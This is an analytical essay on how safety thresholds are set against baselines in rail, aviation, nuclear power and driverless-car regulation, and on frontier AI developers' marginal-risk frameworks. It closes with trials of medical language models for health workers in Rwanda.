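Railways can meet this uniform threshold because trains kill few of their passengers, but it would be extremely strict on the roads. Even Norway's 1.6 road deaths per 100,000 people would exceed it, and the average for high-income countries is 8. A regulator who applied the railway limit to cars would have to refuse a driverless system that halved road deaths in a typical high-income country, leaving the driving to humans, who exceed the limit by more.

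The limit also depends on which country's children are counted. Children die at much higher rates in poor countries, so a poor country that used its own rate in the formula could get a limit several times as loose. The standard has one number for everyone only because it uses the rate from rich countries.

The EU judges whole national railways by a different method. The European Commission used several years of accident records to calculate *national reference values*, the highest levels of risk that each member state may tolerate on its railways. Passengers, staff, people at level crossings and others have separate values. The Commission counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death. In the values published in 2012, Germany's figure for passengers was about 8 weighted deaths per billion kilometres run by passenger trains, and Hungary's was 170.

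For a network whose passenger trains run 100 million kilometres a year, Germany's value allows 0.8 weighted deaths a year and Hungary's allows 17. Ten weighted deaths in a year would be acceptable under Hungary's value but about twelve times the number Germany's allows.

There is also a common ceiling, which gives the scheme the form of the mixed rule, *r* ≤ *b* and *r* ≤ *c*. The Commission set the ceiling at the highest national value or ten times the European average, whichever was lower. For passengers this was 170, Hungary's own value, so the ceiling added nothing to what each country's own record already required. A ceiling set at the worst performer's level can stop countries from exceeding that level, but it cannot make the worst performer improve.

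A defender of the values can say that no government could rebuild its signals and level crossings in a year, and that a target far out of reach would achieve little. EU law separately tells member states to keep improving railway safety where reasonably practicable. A country that exceeds its value has to explain the result and send the Commission a plan for improvement, but it can keep its trains running. The values are therefore a way to detect decline, and Hungary's does not mean that 17 deaths are acceptable.

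The EU is much less flexible about new equipment. Under a 2015 regulation, if engineers set a numerical target for a technical failure that could directly kill many people, the target must be no more than one failure per billion operating hours. The limit is the same in Hungary and Germany, which makes it easier for each to accept equipment the other has approved. The EU therefore applies a local baseline to the rail network, which includes old track, and a uniform limit to new equipment. A driverless car is hard to place in this scheme because makers sell it across borders, but the number of people it kills depends heavily on local roads.

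### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has common international standards because aircraft cross borders every day. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet the international minimum. A country that cannot follow a standard has to report the difference to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Countries whose airlines have crashed more often do not get a looser standard.

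For large passenger aircraft, European and American regulators want any failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Their guidance explains where the number came from. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these accidents resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind:

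(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The limit began as a relative threshold, meant to keep new designs from being less safe than the aircraft already flying. But regulators took the baseline from the whole industry and turned it into a single number for all new designs.

Common standards have not made flying equally safe. African airlines have long had an accident rate several times the world average, partly because some governments supervise airlines poorly. The EU bans airlines it considers unsafe from its airspace, including every airline licensed in some countries. People in those countries still fly with them at home. A uniform rule can therefore still result in a double standard if nobody pays for inspectors to enforce it.

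British nuclear regulation uses fixed figures for individual risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's basic safety level is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an accident will kill a person living near a site, and its objective is 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cost cannot justify a risk above the basic safety level. The figures are the same in rich and poor areas, even if people in the poor areas already die younger.

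The upper figure, 1 in 10,000, also had a comparator. When Britain's Health and Safety Executive defended this limit in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, it pointed out that this was about the average yearly risk of dying in a road accident. British roads have become several times safer, but the limit has stayed the same. If a ministry in an average low-income country made the same comparison today, using WHO's figure of 21 road deaths per 100,000 people, its nuclear limit would be about twice as loose as Britain's. A uniform limit still depends on a baseline that somebody chose, usually in a rich country and often decades ago.

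### Positive risk balance in Germany and the EU

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under the second rule, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and in its third rule it accepted dangers that engineers cannot remove as long as the balance is positive. The German car industry has since treated positive risk balance as its main measure of acceptable safety.

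The rule doesn't specify whose driving counts. German officials would naturally compare a car with drivers in Germany, but the same rule would set a much looser threshold in a country with dangerous roads. Besides reducing overall harm, the commission aimed in the long term to prevent all harm to people, and it asked for as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses a similar comparison for vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route or in certain car parks. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". A robotaxi on slow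 city streets must therefore match the safety of human drivers doing similar work on similar streets, not a national average.

The 2022 text also gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which the Commission took from accident data for cars, lorries, buses and coaches across the EU. Makers may use another measure if they show that it leads to an equally acceptable result.

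Because the figure is per hour, what it allows per kilometre depends on speed:

deaths per billion kilometres = 100 ÷ average speed in km/h

Under the EU figure, a vehicle that averages 50 km/h may cause 2 deaths per billion kilometres, and one that averages 20 km/h may cause 5. Koopman and Widen cite one death per 74 million miles for American drivers and one per 192 million miles for British drivers, or about 8.4 and 3.2 per billion kilometres. A vehicle that only just met the EU figure would be safer than the average British driver only if it averaged more than about 31 km/h. System X, the invented driverless car with 6 deaths per billion kilometres, would exceed the EU figure at either 20 or 50 km/h.

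The threshold is the same throughout the EU, although Romania has nearly four times as many road deaths per person as Sweden. A robotaxi might narrowly miss it and still save lives in Bucharest, or narrowly meet it and be more dangerous than Stockholm's drivers. The regulation partly addresses this by setting common rules for approving the automated system while leaving each member state the right to regulate how the vehicles operate in its traffic and local transport services.

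### Britain's two tests

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions about which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without those vehicles. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

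The two aims can diverge. Suppose people in a country drive 100 billion kilometres a year, with 4 deaths per billion kilometres, so 400 people die. Robotaxis as safe as a competent driver, with 3 deaths per billion kilometres, then replace half of this driving. They are so cheap that people also use them for another 25 billion kilometres of journeys they would otherwise have made by train or not at all. Human drivers now kill 200 people and robotaxis 225, so total road deaths rise to 425 even though each robotaxi drives more safely than the average person. In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman prefers deaths per person to deaths per mile as the final measure, because cheaper travel can increase the number of miles.

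The second aim sets a demanding local baseline, because officials have to compare what happens on the roads with what would have happened on the same roads without automated vehicles. This resembles the idea of marginal risk that AI developers use. But it is hard to use when judging one company's application, because the effect on total travel depends on all the companies together.

### The United Nations rules

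In June 2026 WP.29, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the framework, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two texts have different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and is a template for national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, says that each country is expected to start the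 process of adopting some or all of the template, and to give notice with reasons if it finds that it cannot.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will become law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

The central requirement in the January draft of the global regulation is that an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes this wording, along with rules that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and that the system must follow local traffic law.

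The requirement does not set a number. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use. A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The session report is in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The maker therefore proposes how to measure the competent driver, and the regulator decides whether to accept the proposal.

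Safety campaigners and carmakers both dislike this vagueness. In comments to the American government, Consumer Reports (2026) wrote that comparing a system with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria, and that a safety case that nobody checks independently could become a paper exercise. The Alliance complained that the standard doesn't define the baseline or how to show that a system meets it. But Consumer Reports wants state and local officials to keep their power over driverless cars, while the Alliance argues that makers cannot produce different software for every jurisdiction. That argument is not entirely convincing, because human drivers obey different rules when they cross a state line, and a competent automated driver should too.

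On 31 May 2026, Britain tried to clarify the comparator in a proposal for the document that will guide regulators and makers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), makers would have to explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, "accounting for national specificities". They could start from data on a reference group of drivers or from a description of how a good driver behaves. A longer version from July, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent driver a general concept and allows makers to combine approaches, without presuming that any of them is better. It adds that makers should select, process and interpret driver data appropriately.

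Experts dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes to the guidance in July, according to a status report on GlobalAutoRegs. In September, GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, sent a revised version to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Until WP.29 votes, no country will have agreed to let national differences shape the comparator in this way. Even if WP.29 adopts it, the document will only help people interpret the regulations, not change their text.

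### Whether a competent driver is the same everywhere

Lawyers used the competent and careful driver as a standard long before engineers did. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive dangerously if their driving falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and if the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Jurors apply this test without crash statistics. In the 1971 case *Nettleship v Weston*, the Court of Appeal held even a learner to the standard of a competent driver. The competent driver is a legal standard of conduct, so such a driver would stop at a red light even if most drivers in the town did not.

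Engineers can describe a driver's conduct with numbers that are the same in every country. An earlier United Nations rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, models how a competent driver responds when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then slows at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, this driver travels about 19 metres before braking and 18 metres while braking, or 37 in all, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force. On a loose surface that halves the braking force, the same driver needs about 56 metres. The driver is equally good on both surfaces, but would hit and might kill a pedestrian 45 metres away only on the loose one.

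A uniform standard of driving leads to different risks in different places. Such a standard suits a system that replaces only the driver. It would be unfair to reject an automated driver in a poor country because the ambulances are slow, or to give it credit for driving more safely than drunk drivers.

Makers who start from crash data instead get a separate figure for each country. Suppose a share *s* of all driving is done by people who are drunk, speeding or otherwise dangerous, and that they cause *b*₁ deaths per billion kilometres. If the average is *b*, the rate for competent drivers is:

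competent rate = (*b* − *s* × *b*₁) ÷ (1 − *s*)

The table applies this to two of the invented countries from the worked example, with made-up figures for the dangerous drivers.

| | Country A | Country C |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per billion km | 4 | 25 |
| Share of driving by dangerous drivers | 10% | 20% |
| Their deaths per billion km | 13 | 65 |
| Competent drivers' deaths per billion km | 3 | 15 |

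A competent driver is safer than the average one in both countries, but still five times as deadly in C as in A because C has worse roads, older cars and slower rescue. Using the competent driver as the comparator matters most for system Y, the cheap driverless car with 20 deaths per billion kilometres. Y is safer than the average driver in C but not the competent one, so this test keeps it out. If no better car is coming, that means 5 more deaths per billion kilometres. A competent driver, like a clinician who follows the guidelines, is a demanding comparator that people in the country could still match.

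The choice of reference drivers can reintroduce the local baseline. If a maker in C excluded drunk drivers but kept those who speed, its "competent" driver would be less safe than the one in the table. The phrase "national specificities" could allow this, or it could mean only that a car must recognize local signs and follow local traffic law. Under the proposed guidance, the maker must explain its choice, but this helps only if the regulator has the staff and data to challenge it.

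National differences can also make the standard stricter. On a highway where people walk along the edge in the dark, a careful local driver expects them and slows down. A car that drove there the way a careful German drives on an autobahn would be reckless. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, makers cannot rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. They therefore have to prepare a car for such roads before selling it there.

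The ambiguity is more serious when countries accept foreign approvals. If a maker could win approval in C, where competent drivers cause 15 deaths per billion kilometres, and then sell the same car in A, where they cause 3, A's residents would get C's threshold. If every maker had to meet A's figure instead, X could not be sold in C, where it would save 19 lives per billion kilometres compared with average drivers. A standard of conduct avoids both results, because a car that drives as well as a competent person would in the same vehicle on the same roads should not increase the danger in either country.

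Nobody can check from one country alone that a car will obey another country's traffic rules. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, objects to relying on an audit of the maker's documents to show this. It wants tests on the roads of each country that an approval covers, and physical checks that a car detects when it crosses a border. A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would treat collisions after approval by taking into account the law of the country where they happen. GRVA has also set up a workshop, due to run until November 2028, to help countries apply the two regulations in the same way. Its members will have to decide how much national variation to accept.

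### What a net balance can hide

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated vehicle should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but they think this is only one of several conditions. Some of their criticism concerns measurement. A new robotaxi on empty city streets in good weather will look safe beside an average that includes snow, drunk drivers and 12-year-old cars. In Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so a system could look five times as safe as human drivers just because of where it drives.

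Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. By the rule of thumb used earlier for vaccine side effects, a company would need about 222 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate than the American average, and 576 million for the British average. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each, though Waymo, the largest American operator, has since driven far more. Injuries are more common, so they can be compared sooner. But makers keep changing the software, so part of the safety record always comes from older versions. One bad update or power cut can also affect hundreds of cars at once, which rarely happens with human drivers.

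Koopman and Widen's idea of a *risk subsidy* matters especially where cars are old. A robotaxi company usually brings new vehicles with automatic emergency braking. Suppose human drivers in country C would cause only 17 deaths per billion kilometres in such vehicles, compared with 25 in the cars they have now. Y, with 20 deaths per billion kilometres, still passes the local rule, but its computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. New cars alone would save 8 lives per billion kilometres, but with Y driving them, they save only 5. Koopman and Widen think the public might see a safety claim like Y's as misleading. Those 5 lives are still a real gain if no one except the robotaxi company will bring new cars to C. But if people in C could buy and drive those cars themselves, the regulator would be wrong to compare Y with people driving the old ones.

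The rest of their criticism is about who dies and why. They imagine a system that halves road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car drove through a stop sign. A court would call a person who did this negligent, meaning that they took less care than an ordinary prudent person would. Koopman and Widen think a computer driver should be held to the same standard, even if its average safety record is good. They also want makers to follow industry safety standards, fix specific dangerous faults and avoid moving risk onto vulnerable groups.

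The main reply comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect automated cars would lead to many avoidable deaths, and that it could be right to introduce the cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers. Every extra condition can delay a system that would already save people. In a later essay, Koopman imagines automated cars that cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but the remaining victims are all children hit at school crossings by cars that were speeding and ran red lights. He expects the public to reject these cars. A defender of the cars can answer that banning them would mean 30,000 more deaths a year.

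Unlike the other condition, a rule against negligent driving should rarely lead to extra deaths for long, because a car that runs red lights has a fault that engineers can look for and repair. The regulator can order the repair and, if the cars are saving many lives meanwhile, let them keep running under tighter limits. The reply from Kalra and Groves is therefore a poor defence of a maker who leaves a fault uncorrected when it is cheap to fix.

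A rule against shifting risk from one group to another can increase total deaths if no design change would remove the added risk. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. If slower speeds near pedestrians would prevent the extra 100 deaths, the regulator should require them. If no such change exists, banning the vehicle would save 100 pedestrians but lead to 1,000 more occupant deaths. Koopman and Widen mostly argue that people would not accept such a system, which may be true but doesn't prove that people would be right to reject it. A better reason to hesitate is that the pedestrians face more danger and get none of the benefit. Whether this outweighs a net saving of 900 lives is a moral judgement and can't be settled with crash data.

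An expert report for the European Commission in 2020 took the side of the pedestrians. It recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. If *r*ᵢ is the risk that the new system poses to group *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the risk that the group faces from human drivers now, the condition is:

permit only if *r*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every group *i*

This applies the local rule to each group instead of to the whole population, and it has the same weakness. Where human drivers already kill many pedestrians, *b*ᵢ for pedestrians is high and a mediocre system can easily meet it. The condition is therefore loosest for pedestrians in cities like Addis Ababa, where most people killed on the roads are pedestrians. The same report also recommended that automated vehicles help reduce such inequalities. A competent driver is a better comparator for this purpose, because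 a careful driver gives way to pedestrians even where most drivers do not.

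## Company and government thresholds for the most capable AI models

A driverless car replaces human drivers, so it can make the roads safer, but a model that helps someone write malicious software usually adds to the harm that criminals already do. Under the rule *r* ≤ *b*, a regulator would have to ban every model that gave attackers any net help. Developers of the most capable models (frontier models) therefore ask how much harm a model adds and try to keep that amount small.

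### Estimating the added harm

Marginal risk is *r* − *b*, where *r* is now the total harm expected with the model and *b* the harm expected without it. If *m* is the largest acceptable addition, the rule is:

permit if *r* − *b* ≤ *m*

The local rule is the special case in which *m* is zero.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate both quantities. Researchers write out a scenario, use past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the harm without large language models, and then estimate how much the models would add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to attacks such as phishing, data theft and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for each type of attack:

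expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success.

Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 ransomware attacks a year on small businesses, 2% succeed, and each success costs 500,000 dollars. The baseline harm is then 100 million dollars a year. With a new model's help, they attempt 12,000 attacks and 2.5% succeed, so the expected harm is 150 million dollars a year. The model adds 50 million, so if the permitted increase *m* is 40 million, the developer cannot release it in this form.

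The developer could still release the model in another form, because whether it is acceptable depends on how people get access to it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's own service. If the factor were 0.3 for vetted customers only, the added harm would fall to 15 million and the model would pass. If it were 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify, the added harm would be 100 million.

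The limit should be an absolute amount of harm rather than a percentage increase over the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be a much greater loss than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. A percentage limit would also depend heavily on an uncertain baseline. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year (with a range of 100 billion to 1 trillion), while victims reported 16.6 billion dollars of losses to the FBI in 2024. A 1% limit would allow an extra 5 billion dollars of harm based on the global estimate, but 166 million based on the FBI's figure.

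Some dangers, such as losing control of a highly capable AI system, have never occurred, so there is no baseline rate of harm to subtract. For these, *b* is zero, and a limit on marginal risk is the same as a limit on total risk.

### What developers compare their models with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps novices make known weapons meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it releases the model. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

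The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic's position has changed more. In its first policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer commits the company to keeping its models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

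Anthropic's policy now lets it justify a decision partly by the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. If it does so while the industry's total risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. But for novel biological and chemical weapons, the policy also has a fixed baseline, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

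Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework compares the harm from cyberattacks with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the framework also lets the company cite small increases in risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model. The same assessment scored every developer below 25% on stating its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

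### How the baseline rises

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Two developers can therefore both report a small marginal risk and mean different things. Some developers don't measure the baseline at all. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

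Ziosi and colleagues are particularly concerned that comparing new models with those already on the market could create a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises so gradually that nobody notices. In the ransomware example, suppose each new model adds 40 million dollars a year to the harm caused by earlier models. Every release passes, but after five releases the annual harm has risen from 100 million to 300 million dollars. If the baseline were fixed at the world before AI, the second release would fail. The railway principle GAMAB also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires each system to be at least as safe as the last, so the risk cannot rise.

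Comparison with rivals can also excuse every developer for harm they cause together. Suppose two developers are each about to release a model that would raise harm from $100 million to $150 million, and attackers need only one of the models. Each developer can truthfully argue that its model adds no harm because the other will be available anyway, yet together the two releases add $50 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse version, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

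The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, makes the case against a fixed baseline in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It accepts that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", but argues that a developer held to a fixed baseline could be at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards. The safety argument against a fixed baseline is stronger than this commercial one. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, strict safeguards on a new one prevent little harm and may keep useful help from honest users.

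That argument depends on the older model staying available. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall open weights. A developer that releases open weights because a rival offers a similar closed model therefore makes a reversible risk permanent.

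Even when a rival's model really is permanent, the comparison shows only that one company's restraint would achieve little, not that the total risk is acceptable. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival helps, but the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI's safeguards may fall. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its share of the total is small. This makes the rise in total risk easier to see but doesn't set a limit on it.

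### Limits that do not depend on rivals

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum standard that outsiders can audit and that companies may exceed. They would convert the wording of each company's thresholds into expected harm per year, then set one limit for all companies. They can estimate this harm for cyberattacks, although many of the inputs are their own provisional judgements. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they use the speed of progress instead of expected harm, and look for a model that breaks the earlier trend.

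A guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm, but a country could recover from the smaller loss and perhaps not from the larger. A regulator who cares about recovery therefore needs to limit the chance of very large losses as well as expected harm.

Raman and colleagues focus on such outcomes and recommend wide safety margins. They would set the limit at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes severe. For open-weight models, they suggest a limit as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert. They would sometimes ignore a model's safeguards when judging its risk, because users could get around nearly all those available in early 2025. They also suggest comparing the upper end of an estimate's uncertainty range with the limit. If the added harm in the ransomware example were probably $30 million but might be $60 million,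 the model would exceed a $40 million limit under this test, even though the central estimate is below it.

These limits are still partly relative, because Raman and colleagues compare the model with what people could do without AI. They object to a baseline that moves with each release. A fixed baseline becomes harder to test over time, because researchers can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021, and defences against attack have changed since then. But these are problems of measurement, and a developer can't make them worse by releasing another model.

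Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to using average human performance as the limit in military and other safety-critical systems. AI fails differently and less predictably than people do, so a similar average error rate may hide new dangers. They also argue that the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept, and that engineers should only estimate it. Nearly all the thresholds above fail this test because the companies that profit from the models wrote them.

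### When the harm crosses borders

Country C, in the earlier example about driverless cars, could accept a dangerous car because most of the people at risk lived in C. A frontier model is different. Suppose that a model released in C adds 50 million dollars of ransomware damage a year, of which 5 million falls on businesses in C and the rest on businesses abroad. A regulator who counted only domestic harm would see a tenth of the total. The sum has to include every country *i* where the model could cause harm:

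permit if the sum of (*r*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over all countries ≤ *m*

C's high baseline does not justify raising *m*, because people in C can accept more cybercrime for themselves but not for people abroad. Limiting the release to C would not protect people abroad, because attackers in C can reach computers in other countries and anyone can copy open weights.

A defender of local choice could answer that a poor country may need the model's benefits more than a rich one does. This is a good argument for giving the country access to the model with the same safeguards as elsewhere, but not for weakening them. In practice, poor countries mostly have risks imposed on them by others. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so people in Kenya bear risks that companies and governments in those two countries have accepted.

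### A local threshold for African countries

A model's risk also depends on where people use it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, makes this explicit. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests designed in rich countries can miss dangers in African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and a failure in one service can quickly disrupt others. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

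OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts economic damage as severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues compare the effect of a $200 billion loss in the United Kingdom and Kenya. In the United Kingdom, it would be about 6% of annual output, and the government could cover much of it from reserves and borrowing. In Kenya, it would exceed annual output. A $10 billion loss would be a national disaster in Kenya but fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

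They therefore count a loss as severe if it reaches 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what its economy produces in a year.

| Country | GDP (dollars) | Severe loss at 5% (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.6 trillion | 180 billion |
| Kenya | 130 billion | 6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 822 million | 41 million |

This threshold is local, but it works in the opposite way to a local baseline. Under *r* ≤ *b*, people who already face more harm get a looser limit. Under the 5% rule, people in a smaller economy get a stricter one, because a smaller loss is enough to overwhelm them. A regulator could combine it with one probability for everyone:

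permit if the chance of a loss of at least 5% of GDP is no higher than *c* in any country

Kenyans would then have the same protection against a loss of 6.5 billion dollars as the British have against one of 180 billion.

The 5% rule can still be looser than a fixed amount. In the United States, with a GDP of about 30 trillion dollars, a loss would have to reach 1.5 trillion dollars to meet the threshold. California's law on frontier AI counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 1 billion dollars of damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Kenya's threshold under the 5% rule, 6.5 billion dollars, is well above California's figure, and the rule is stricter than that figure only in economies smaller than 20 billion dollars. A rule that never weakened protection would use the lower of 5% of GDP and a fixed sum.

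Ireri and colleagues do not adjust death counts for a country's wealth or size, which avoids treating a Kenyan life as worth less than a British one. Their main threshold is death or grave injury for thousands of people, though hundreds within weeks also count. They count only harm that would not have happened without frontier AI, so their approach still relies on marginal risk. They propose the threshold as a guide for designing safety tests. Testing every model separately for each country would be expensive, but evaluators might reduce the cost by grouping countries with similar power grids, health services or banking systems.

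### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets no number for acceptable risk. Makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical tools and police face recognition systems, will have to reduce risks until the *residual risk*, the risk left after safeguards, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify what to compare that risk with. Makers must take account of the state of the art in AI, but that refers to technical practice, not how well people do the same job.

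A maker could therefore argue that a diagnostic tool is acceptable because it makes fewer mistakes than local doctors, and the Act neither endorses nor forbids this argument. But once a system meets the Act's requirements, its maker can generally sell it throughout the EU. A tool judged acceptable by comparison with weak hospitals in one member state could then be used in another with better hospitals. This gives regulators a reason to prefer the same baseline across the EU, although the Act doesn't set one.

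For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks at Union level". The duty concerns harm in the EU, so a severe loss in Kenya would not clearly count. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows it. OpenAI will not deploy a model unless the residual risk is "within acceptable levels", with a safety margin. It judges this partly by tiers of capability, which again compare models with search engines and the tools of 2021, comparators that OpenAI chose and the law does not specify.

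The code does allow one comparison between models. A template based on the code by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". A developer can do less testing if a new model is at least about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. This is closer to GAMAB than to a comparison with rivals' released models, because the older model must have acceptable risk. The baseline risk could still rise gradually if developers interpreted "similarly" loosely.

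## Trials of medical AI in clinics with few doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. Nurses, community health workers and other staff with shorter training provide much of the care. Several research teams have tested whether a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can help these workers. Ferlito and Mertes complained that digital tools often reach poor patients without clinical testing, so these trials are welcome exceptions.

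A regulator who applies the local rule, *r* ≤ *b*, needs evidence about harm to patients. Most of the trials instead record *process measures*, such as whether an answer is accurate or a clinician's notes are complete. Measuring *patient outcomes*, such as whether people recover, takes longer and requires far more patients. So far, the benefits of AI have looked smaller when researchers measured something closer to patient outcomes.

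### Written answers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams et al., 2026) compared answers from five LLMs with answers from 14 general practitioners and 6 senior nurses. The questions were about typical patients and came from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Nurses discarded the unclear ones, leaving 5,609. Senior doctors scored the answers to 506 of these from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions.

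All five models scored higher than the clinicians. The best, Google's Gemini-2, averaged 4.49, which was 0.83 points above the general practitioners. Scores fell by about 0.15 when the models worked in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but stayed above the clinicians'. An LLM's answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $3.80 to $5.43 for a clinician's.

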